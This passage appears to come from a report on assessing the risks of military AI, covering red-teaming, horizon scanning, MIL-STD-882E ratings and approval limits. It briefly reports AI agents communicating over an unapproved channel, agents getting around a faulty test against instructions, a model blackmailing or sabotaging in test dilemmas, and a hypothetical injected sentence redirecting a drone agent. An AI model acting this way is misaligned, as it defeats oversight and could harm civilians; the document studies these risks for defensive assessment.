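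The method takes more work than a checklist. A system with 12 commands produces 48 questions at the third step alone, and most of them need several scenarios. The method also depends on an accurate drawing of the system. The OpenAI agents that used an unapproved bulletin board were supposed to be isolated, so a drawing of the intended system would have had no lines between them, and analysts working from it would not have asked what the agents might tell one another.

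### Attackers and players

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail, as an enemy would. It needs access to the system and a goal, such as getting the stage C agent to leave a road unwatched, but nobody has to predict how the team will achieve it. The team finds failures that have actually happened, which are harder to dismiss than risks drawn on a diagram. Stix and colleagues recommend red-teaming and threat modelling to look for failures that spread across connected systems.

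Red teams miss attacks that require more time, skill or access than they have. Gray Swan's public contest drew thousands of participants, but a classified tool might get five testers for two weeks. The fiscal 2026 defence act gives this kind of work some protection by barring the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams without a certification to Congress, according to Legis1, a site that covers US legislation.

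People looking for ways to attack a system may also overlook failures that involve no attacker. AISI discovered one such failure only because it had accidentally set an impossible exercise. Red teams could include a few impossible tasks on purpose. An army might order the stage C agent to find a vehicle that isn't there and see what it does when the search keeps failing.

Wargames can show how other people might react to an AI agent's behaviour. If a red team shows that the agent can mistake a border patrol for a raiding party, a wargame could explore how the neighbouring government would respond. The organisers supply a scenario, players and rules, and learn what the players decided and why. A tabletop exercise is a cheaper version in which participants talk through the scenario. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes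 one held at the Pentagon in April 2026 that also examined gaps in policy.

Organisers of a war game can lose a finding by overruling it. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side in a simulated war in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the American side could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had a practical reason, since thousands of troops still had to practise the later parts of the plan, but the restart also made it easy to treat the result as an interruption. An assessor should record a surprise like this before anyone resets the game.

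Wargames cannot reveal a hazard that their rules leave out. As with the simulated crises, a surprising move in one game is better treated as something to test than as a prediction.

### Horizon scanning and the Steering Committee

Horizon scanners look for early signs of change in research papers, suppliers' announcements, incident reports and intelligence about other states, rather than starting from a particular system. They list developments to watch and questions for the people who assess each system. For example, scanners who read about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have asked whether the language model in stage B might soon gain similar hacking skills.

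Much of the work of scanning for new risks goes into checking false alarms. In an invented example, scanners look at 1,000 developments in a year, of which 10 will turn out to matter. They flag 8 of those 10 and miss the other two. They also flag 5 percent of the 990 that don't matter, so only about one in seven of their roughly 58 flags is important. This problem is typical of any search for rare events. Scanners will also miss much of what rivals and companies keep secret.

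Congress has ordered the Pentagon to do some of this work. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it, and the other members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee has six tasks:

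1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks.
2. Analyse where current and emerging technologies are heading, and which of them could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).
3. Assess how American adversaries may develop and use AI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks could affect commanders.
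5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, including ways for people to override it.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but section 1535 does not define the term. Members could therefore disagree about whether a system is close to AGI even if they agree about what it can do.

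The second task comes with a list of technologies to study, including AI agents, new chip designs, and computing hardware modelled on the brain. The last item is any other technology that the committee considers appropriate. Members can therefore look for something that Congress did not foresee, but nothing requires them to.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy defence secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

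It is unclear whether the committee has met. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public evidence as of 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met, and there appears to have been no announcement since. The act does not require the Pentagon to disclose either event, so the committee may be working out of public view. A separate White House task force on AI has been more visible. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that it had formally adopted its charter.

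Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could push the Pentagon to plan for advanced AI, but they see several ways it could become a formality. It may meet only three or four times before its report is due. The act gives it no staff or budget of its own, and its senior members might hand the work to subordinates who have less authority to settle disagreements. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans, and Basumallik and colleagues consider such attention from Congress valuable.

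Quarterly meetings are also infrequent for horizon scanning. AISI sharply raised its estimate of the pace of cyber progress after three months, about the longest gap the act allows between meetings. Such a committee would need other people to scan continuously and a way to act between meetings on what they find.

### How much a search has missed

A search cannot reveal exactly what it missed, but the pattern of its findings contains some information about how much is left. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a version of this problem as British codebreakers in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is

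*P*(new type) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

where *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *N* is the total number of findings.

Suppose a red team reports 80 failures of the stage C agent, and assessors sort them into 20 types, eight of which have come up only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 8/80, or 10 percent. If the team reports four failures a day, it should expect a new type about every two and a half days, so the army would be stopping too early if it ended the search now. If only one type had come up once, the estimate would be 1.25 percent, and another week of the same testing would be harder to justify.

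The formula is based on how many of the findings would have been new if they had arrived last. Eight of the 80 would have been, because no other finding shared their type. If the order of the findings is random, the last one had an 8 in 80 chance of being new, and the next one should have nearly the same chance.

With so few findings, the estimate is rough. If five of the types had come up exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the margin of error at about 10 percentage points, so the plausible range would be nearly zero to 20 percent. The estimate also doesn't measure how many types remain or how severe they are. The missing 10 percent could be one moderately common fault or a hundred rare ones, and it could include a fault capable of starting a war.

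The estimate also depends on how assessors define the types of risk. Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 of the risks in the MIT repository to their 24 subdomains. With that many findings in so few categories, the formula cannot give more than 1.6 percent, however many kinds of risk are missing from all 74 documents. Narrower types would usually give a higher estimate. Testers who share tips can lower the estimate by repeatedly reporting the same failures, so assessors should count repeated reports only when testers found the failure independently.

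The Good–Turing estimate is valid only if the next finding comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it fails when the system gains a new capability. Eighty failures found at stage B contain no information about the hazards of steering drones, because the stage B tool could not steer them. Even if the estimate had fallen to 1 percent just before the upgrade, it would not apply to the upgraded tool. Assessors should start a new count when the supplier replaces the model or the tool gains an ability. They should also keep a separate count for each method of finding failures, since two weeks of red-teaming will rarely find a fault that takes six months of use to appear.

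Adversaries make the assumption false even if the system stays the same. The red team's 80 findings reflect what its members happened to try, but an enemy chooses attacks with a purpose and may know which ones the army has already fixed. If the army fixes all 20 types, an enemy has good reason to look for a 21st. The next attack that works in war is then almost certain to be of a new type, even if the next failure that the red team reports has only a 10 percent chance of being new.

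## Rating a risk whose probability is unknown

American weapons programmes rate hazards using the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It combines four categories of severity with five levels of probability.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
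| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard is rated catastrophic, the highest severity level, if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. A strike that kills one farmer therefore gets the same severity rating as one that starts a nuclear war. Programmes can get approval for a tailored scale, and an army would need one to rate the risks of using AI to advise on border incidents.

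Choosing the row is harder. Under the standard, the preferred basis is data on how often a mishap occurs. Without such data, assessors rely on descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". Two careful people could read that phrase differently. They would rate a catastrophic hazard High if they chose "occasional", but only Medium if they chose "improbable".

### What 300 clean trials prove

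An army might hope to find the right row by testing. Suppose the classifier at stage A of the illustration gets through 300 trials without once marking an ambulance as a target. If it makes this error with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

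(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

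An error rate just under 1 percent would be far too high for many military uses. At the Iran campaign's pace of 340 strikes a day, it would mean about three wrong strikes daily. A test of this size can easily miss rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73 percent chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Cutting that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100.

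The standard's "improbable" level generally means less than one in a million, which would take 3 million failure-free trials to support. Butler and Finelli made this argument for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Civil aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, so a failure-free test would have to run for 3 billion hours, about 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs would shorten that to 340 years. Butler and Finelli also doubted that combining several separately written programs would avoid the need for such long tests, because the programs may not fail independently. If an army has three language models check one another, they may also fail together if they learned from similar data.

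Testing is more useful when the reliability target is modest. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing the stage A classifier on 3,000 pictures is a small job. A realistic trial of the stage C agent involves drones, officers and a training area, and even 300 trials would take 150 days at two a day.

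Requiring a test run with no errors also rejects many good systems. A classifier with an error rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, would complete 300 trials without an error only 22 percent of the time. A test that allows some errors has to be longer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the approximate interval *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*/*n*), where *p̂* is the error rate in the test, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If the observed rate is 0.5 percent, about 770 trials would put the upper end of that interval at 1 percent.

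The 95 percent confidence level means that a classifier with an error rate of 1 percent or more would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular classifier's error rate is below 1 percent also depends on what assessors believed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends stating those beliefs openly, because relying on a cautious bound can lead to bad decisions.

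For example, an army might compare the new classifier with an older one whose error rate is known to be 0.8 percent. If it took the bound of 1 percent as the new classifier's error rate, it would keep the old one. But after 300 trials without an error, an assessor who began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely would put the chance that the new one is better at 91 percent. The drawback is that assessors can dispute the starting beliefs. Another common "neutral" starting point gives a 95 percent bound of 0.64 percent instead of 1 percent.

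### Conditions outside the test

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will face in use. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. If the classifier's 300 error-free trials all took place in clear weather and a tenth of its missions will be over snow, the test puts no limit on the error rate over snow. The upper bound on the error rate for all missions together is 0.9 × 1 percent plus 0.1 × 100 percent, or 10.9 percent. Engineers may have good reasons to think that the classifier will not fail every time over snow, but those reasons must rest on evidence other than this test.

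Existing test cases often have the wrong mix of conditions, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. They may also be too similar. If the 300 pictures were 30 nearly identical frames from each of ten flights, they might provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, and the bound would be about 26 percent.

A supplier can also make a test unrepresentative by training on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional dilemmas that gave it an incentive to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about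 3 percent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 percent.

Separate audits found no matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall. In another experiment, they trained the model on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour on the original test just as much using one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an audit. Two models could therefore have the same test score but behave quite differently elsewhere.

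An army that tests a model on published cases, or on cases its supplier has seen, may be measuring only the model's practice on such cases. The army could write its own cases and keep them secret. But the supplier needs to see failures to fix them, and once it has seen a case, that case no longer provides independent evidence. The army would therefore need a steady supply of new cases.

### Degree of control in place of probability

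MIL-STD-882E has a partial solution for software. It describes the probability that a software function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Assessors instead use the amount of control the software has, which they combine with severity to get a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
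|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of a planned intervention to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
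| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing. The process described in a briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association is to start with a hazard and its severity, find the control category, look up the index, and check whether the programme has done the required tasks. If it has not, the standard assigns a risk level by default.

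| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

The default is the most useful part of the method for emerging risks because it counts missing analysis as risk. Under the software rules, someone must either fund that analysis or formally accept the higher risk level. On an ordinary matrix, a hazard that nobody has studied can be rated "improbable" just because there are no reports of it.

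The method still does not produce a failure rate. The standard states that the criticality matrix is not an assessment of risk, and completing the tasks only gives more confidence that the software will work as specified. The tasks also suit conventional programs better than AI. An engineer can read the few thousand lines of code that run a large language model, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can check that way. A programme office might therefore have to leave the code analysis for index 1 incomplete and record a High risk.

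The 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E is still in force, with one amendment, Change 1, issued in September 2023. Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) lists the addition of harm to civilians among the changes, but not any change to the software tables. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still gives the amended standard as the current version.

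A 2023 briefing to the same industry association noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if senior officials approved a revision. The Army's aviation and missile safety office has been developing its own approach, which Mutuel (2024) outlined in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

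### The three stages, with careful and hurried analysts

Only the software's degree of control changes between stages of the illustration. The severity stays catastrophic because a wrong recommendation at any stage could kill civilians.

| Stage | Control category if people review carefully | Index | Index if people approve in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifier | 4, because an analyst checks every picture | 3 | 1 |
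| B: language model | 3, because analysts rely on its summaries but can open the pictures | 2 | 1 |
| C: agent | 1 or 2, because it steers the drones and chooses the officer's evidence | 1 | 1 |

These ratings are debatable. A strict assessor would put stage A in category 3, because category 4 covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for the two milder kinds of harm. Stage B belongs in category 3 only if it has several independent safeguards, and an analyst who opens pictures "when in doubt" may be the only safeguard. At stage C, the choice between categories 1 and 2 depends on whether anyone can check the agent's pictures against another source, but both categories lead to index 1.

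The last column depends on how people use the tool. If an analyst approves each target within three seconds, nobody can realistically notice an error, and the classifier in effect decides what goes forward. Its index then moves from 3 to 1, and the programme must analyse its design and code as well, even though the software has not changed. The army could restore the original index by giving analysts more time, which may be cheaper.

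MIL-STD-882E does not set a minimum review time, so a programme could still claim category 4 because an analyst is formally able to say no. The Department of the Air Force (2026) has stricter safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs wind tunnels and engine test cells. These rules put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, so an assessor who counts a human action as a main safeguard can rate the probability of a mishap no lower than level C. MIL-STD-882E labels that level "occasional", and a catastrophic hazard at that level is a High risk.

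The range from 0.001 to 0.1 matters a great deal in practice. With the stage A classifier's 3 percent error rate, an invented workload of 340 recommendations a day would contain about ten errors. If analysts miss one error in 1,000, a wrong target gets through roughly every 100 days. If they miss one in ten, about one gets through every day, and if automation bias and haste make them miss half, about five do. Even these figures depend on the analysts' mistakes being unrelated to the classifier's, and a blurred picture could easily mislead both.

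### Two schemes for military AI

MIL-STD-882E covers every kind of defence equipment. Two other schemes deal specifically with military AI. In one, the assessor starts from the hazard, and in the other, from the system's purpose.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They build up a risk from four parts:

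- Hazard: for example, a large warhead or software that goes on learning in the field.
- Exposure: who and what is within reach.
- Vulnerability: why those people or things would suffer, for example because they cannot leave the area.
- Response: what reduces the harm, such as a remote off switch or a limit on where the weapon can fly.

The parts can interact, for example when one malfunction causes others. Blanchard and colleagues also count risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to deploy it before testing is complete, and risks from regulation, such as giving up a weapon that would have spared civilians.

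The assessor then places the risk on a matrix with five levels of severity and five equal bands of probability. The paper's example matrix is very coarse. It rates "serious" harm as negligible whenever the probability is below 20 percent, so a one-in-six chance gets the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance. Blanchard and colleagues describe the matrix as a starting point.

They also propose a correction for weak evidence from the risk researcher Terje Aven. A low probability based on weak knowledge can count the same as a probability one band higher based on strong knowledge. A risk of serious harm in the lowest probability band would then be rated high instead of negligible. For a new type of risk, this correction could affect the rating more than the original estimate does.

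A rating does not settle how much risk people should tolerate. For that, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*)

*I* is how far the weapon interferes with a principle such as sparing civilians, *C* is how important the military benefit is in the particular case, and *a* and *b* are the general weights of the two interests. If *a* and *b* are equal, severe interference (scored 4) and a moderate benefit (scored 2) give a ratio of 2, which favours the civilians. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply real numbers because any they chose could seem arbitrary. Negotiators can use the formula to identify which judgements they disagree about, but they still have to make those judgements themselves.

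Shanahan, in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, published by the law blog Opinio Juris, starts from what the system is for. Jack Shanahan is a retired American general who led Project Maven in its early years. His five levels build on a model by a retired Indian general, R. S. Panwar:

1. Weapons with excessive risk, which most states would agree not to use or even develop. The main example is AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons.
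2. Permitted weapons with high risk.
3. Permitted weapons with medium risk, which would normally include purely defensive ones.
4. Critical decision-support systems, which have a direct connection to fighting, such as a model that plans attacks.
5. Non-critical decision-support systems, such as personnel or finance software.

Officials can use this list on the day a system arrives, without any probabilities and before anyone has found a hazard. But it puts all three stages of the illustration at level 4, because they are all decision support for fighting. It would put a language model that advises a government in a nuclear crisis at the same level, where Shanahan suggests that the tolerance for risk might be higher than for weapons. He lists other factors, including whether the effects are reversible and how destructive they could be, but mainly for sorting weapons. Applying them to decision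 support too would correct much of the problem.

The schemes differ most when someone discovers a new hazard. Suppose a red team finds that a sentence planted in a captured document can redirect one of the stage C agent's drones. Blanchard and colleagues wrote their scheme for autonomous weapons, so it applies here by analogy.

| Scheme | Rating before the discovery | Rating after it |
|---|---|---|
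| MIL-STD-882E | Index 1 for the agent's other catastrophic hazards | Index 1 for this hazard too, and the red team's result goes into the hazard record |
| Blanchard and colleagues | None for this hazard | Low if the harm is major and the probability is in the bottom band, raised to high because the knowledge is weak |
| Shanahan | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Only the scheme by Blanchard and colleagues gives the discovery its own rating, which depends on how much people know. It also requires the most judgement, and it cannot rate a hazard until somebody has identified it. An army could sensibly use Shanahan's levels to decide how thoroughly to search a new system for hazards, then use the detailed method only on the hazards it finds.

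### Criticism of risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox Jr. set out the main criticisms of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One is that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. In the sample numbers in MIL-STD-882E's appendix, "occasional" covers probabilities from 0.001 to just under 0.01. A hazard that would cost $10 million, with a probability of 0.001, is catastrophic and occasional, so it is rated High. Its expected cost is $10,000. A hazard that would cost $9 million, with a probability of 0.009, is critical and occasional, so it is rated only Serious, but its expected cost is $81,000.

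A risk matrix can rank risks least accurately when the more severe events are rarer, which is common. In an example based on Cox's, a two-by-two matrix splits probability and severity at 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates as medium because it is in the upper half of one scale. A risk with 0.375 on both scales rates as low. But multiplying probability by severity gives 0.09 for the medium risk and 0.14 for the low one. If the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "low" risk is larger than every "medium" one, so picking at random would work better than trusting the matrix.

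One reply is that expected cost is the wrong measure. The Air Force acknowledges in its rules for the Arnold complex that the matrix does not scale severity and probability in proportion, and presents this as an expression of aversion to hazards. Such aversion is a fair reason to rate a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance, but it can't justify the ranking of the $10 million and $9 million hazards, which are almost equally severe and differ ninefold in probability.

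Others have tried to fix the matrix. Blanchard and colleagues describe a proposal to replace sharp categories with overlapping ones, so that a small change in an estimate no longer causes a jump in the rating. Another proposal uses continuous scales and draws a band around each risk to show the uncertainty. Both would help with the two hazards above, but neither supplies a missing probability. If there is no data on a hazard, its band might stretch across the whole chart.

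A chart like that would at least show the uncertainty, and assessors can get a similar result from the ordinary matrix by reading the rating in every row that the evidence allows. For the planted sentence, that might be every row from "improbable" to "frequent", so the rating would run from Medium to High. Since no row in the catastrophic column is Low, the assessor can rule out Low without estimating the probability. Under the Arnold rules, assessors may not leave out a hazard just because nobody can quantify it, which is a useful safeguard.

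### Field now, field gradually or wait

A commander given a risk rating that ranges from Medium to High still needs a way to decide what to do. Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. One is minimax regret, which Leonard Savage described in 1951. Regret is the difference between the outcome of the chosen option and the outcome of the best option in the same circumstances. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

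In the illustration, an army could deploy stage B everywhere now, start with two headquarters, or wait a year for more tests. The tool may have a serious hidden fault. All the values are invented.

| Option | Value if sound | Value if faulty | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field everywhere now | 10 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Field gradually | 6 | −6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
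| Wait a year | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the army should field gradually, because that option has the smallest maximum regret, 6. Precaution has many versions, and a strict one is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule the army should wait, because the worst outcome of waiting is 0, compared with −20 and −6 for the other two options.

The precautionary advice depends on treating waiting as harmless. Suppose a war might break out during the year. If it did and the tool was sound, the army would score 5 if it had fielded the tool everywhere, −3 if it had begun gradually and −15 if it had waited. The worst outcome of waiting is now −15, so the strict precautionary rule favours fielding gradually. Minimax regret still favours it as well, with a largest regret of 8 against 20 for either alternative. A precautionary argument is therefore incomplete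 if it lists only the dangers of the new system.

Gradual fielding scores well because a fault at two headquarters is assumed to do less damage than the same fault everywhere. This is plausible for a tool that writes summaries, because an analyst may catch its errors. It is much less plausible for the stage C agent, because a single strike on a neighbour's border guards could start a war wherever the agent is in use. If the damage from a fault is set at 100 for both gradual and immediate full fielding, waiting scores best under both rules, even with the possible war included.

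The army can also ask how likely a fault would have to be to change the decision. In the table, if *q* is the probability of a serious fault, fielding everywhere is worth 10 − 30*q* on average, fielding gradually 6 − 12*q*, and waiting 0. Fielding gradually is best when *q* is between 22 and 50 percent. Officers who cannot agree on a figure may still agree on whether it lies in that range.

A known defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose a staff officer proposes spending the money on extra analysts instead, which would be worth 5 if the tool is faulty and −10 if it is sound. That option has a largest regret of 20, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best possible result with a faulty tool from 0 to 5, which increases the largest regret of gradual fielding to 11, while that of waiting stays at 10. The rule now recommends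 waiting, although the tool and the original three options have not changed. An official could therefore get a preferred answer by adding a carefully chosen bad option, so the army should fix its list of options before anyone fills in the values.

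## Approving a system when its risks are partly unknown

Once assessors have rated a system's known risks, a named official has to decide whether the army may use it. A formal decision to use the system despite the remaining risk is called risk acceptance. Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, a programme executive officer can accept a Serious one, and only the service's acquisition chief can accept a High one. The standard requires risk acceptance only for known hazards, so no official has to accept the risk from hazards that assessors have not found.

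Along with the ratings, the file given to the official should identify the exact version of the software, the use and setting the assessors had in mind, the evidence behind each rating, and the questions the assessors could not answer. The people who compile the file tend to leave out the unanswered questions because they usually want the system approved.

The official can approve the system, approve it with limits, ask for more evidence, or refuse. Some rules also allow a waiver, which is permission to skip a required review or condition. Granting a waiver differs from accepting a risk because the official may not have seen an assessment of the risk first.

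### An assurance case for stage B

An assurance case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer breaks that main claim into smaller claims and gives the reasoning and evidence for each. Britain's defence ministry has required a version of the assurance case, called the safety case, for its equipment since the 1990s.

Suppose the main claim is that the stage B tool is acceptably safe for ranking possible targets at two headquarters for 90 days. A short case, with invented figures, might look like this:

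| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's list is accurate enough to start from | The test pictures came from the same area and season | 60 errors in 2,000 pictures | Supported for that area and season |
| The summaries match the pictures and reports | Checkers compared summaries with their sources | 6 of 600 were materially wrong | Supported |
| Analysts catch most wrong summaries | An exercise ran at the normal working pace | Analysts caught 34 of 40 planted errors | Supported at that pace |
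| Text in a captured document cannot change the ranking | The supplier has told the model to ignore instructions in documents | None | Unsupported |

The last claim has a plausible reason behind it but no evidence. The approver could send the tool to a red team, or refuse to approve it until someone has run the tests. A quicker option is to stop feeding the tool captured documents, which would make the claim unnecessary, but the analysts would lose whatever the model would have found in them. The approver should not let the writer soften the claim to "is unlikely to change the ranking", because there is no evidence for the softer claim either.

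Even the supported claims may not be enough to establish the main one. If the two headquarters produce 200 summaries a day, about two will be materially wrong, and analysts who miss 15 percent of errors will pass on about two wrong summaries a week. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on a limit the army should have set before anyone saw the results.

A case can also omit a claim. This one doesn't address whether the army's records of buildings are up to date. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts how American forces, early in the war with Iran, mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A classifier and a language model could both work perfectly and still recommend such a strike from outdated records.

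The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had left more than 40 percent of its hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The gaps could have been found, but nobody with the power to ground the aircraft acted on them.

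Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging their writers to collect evidence that a system is safe. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which the writer lists the reasons a claim might be false and tries to rule out each one. For the claim about analysts, the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones, or the analysts may have been more alert because they knew it was an exercise. An approver who sees that nobody has ruled out either doubt will trust the 34 out of 40 result less. The method can only address doubts that somebody has thought of.

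### Limits that stand in for evidence

Removing captured documents from the tool's inputs is an example of a limit that makes up for missing evidence. An approval of stage B might contain several:

| Limit | Terms | What it does about hazards nobody has found |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Two headquarters, open country only | Keeps most civilians out of reach of a mistake |
| Time | 90 days, after which the approval lapses | Forces someone to look at the evidence again |
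| Targets | Military vehicles, no buildings | Avoids relying on the records of buildings |
| Permitted tools | May read drone pictures and the army's own reports; may not steer drones or reach other networks | Gives a model with an unexpected skill less to use it on |

An approver can calculate how much a limited approval reduces exposure to a hidden fault without knowing how common the fault is. Two headquarters using the tool for 90 days add up to 180 headquarters-days, while 100 headquarters using it for a year add up to 36,500. If the fault is equally likely to cause a failure on any of those days, the limited approval exposes the army to about one two-hundredth as many failures as the full year of use.

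The trial is much weaker evidence for expansion. By the rule of three, 180 headquarters-days without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.7 percent per headquarters-day. At 100 headquarters, that rate would mean more than one failure a day. An army that goes straight from a clean trial to full deployment is therefore taking on risks that the trial could not have measured. Going from two headquarters to ten would be easier to justify.

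If an AI tool might cause a strike on a neighbouring country's border guards, the useful limit is how close to the border it can be used. Limiting the number of headquarters that use it does not help when a single failure could be a disaster.

The army also has to enforce the limits from outside the model. Vaid's agents had written instructions not to get around the faulty test, but most of those that saw a cheat accepted got around the test anyway. If the stage B model has no account on the drone network, it can't steer a drone, even if someone plants a sentence telling it to. Limits on place and targets are harder to enforce this way because they depend on people. Headquarters staff who have used the tool happily for 40 days in open country may not switch it off when the fighting moves into a town.

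### Readiness criteria for AI

Engineers often judge new equipment by its technology readiness level, on a nine-level scale that NASA developed. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 7, a prototype has worked in the setting where it will be used, and at level 9, the finished system has succeeded in real missions.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the technology readiness scale misses factors that matter for AI in combat systems. It proposes a similar framework for AI, which officials would use to judge whether a system has met standards of performance, transparency and human integration. It contends that armed forces could start using the framework soon with existing tools for testing and data evaluation.

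Human integration is a valuable addition because an ordinary readiness level would be the same whether analysts reviewed the stage A classifier's targets carefully or approved them within seconds.

Readiness levels suit AI less well than hardware. A jet engine that has reached level 9 stays there unless someone redesigns it. A classifier can be mature over summer farmland but untested over snow, and a supplier's update can invalidate some earlier test results. An army would need to attach each readiness score to one version, one use and one setting, losing much of the simplicity that makes a scale attractive.

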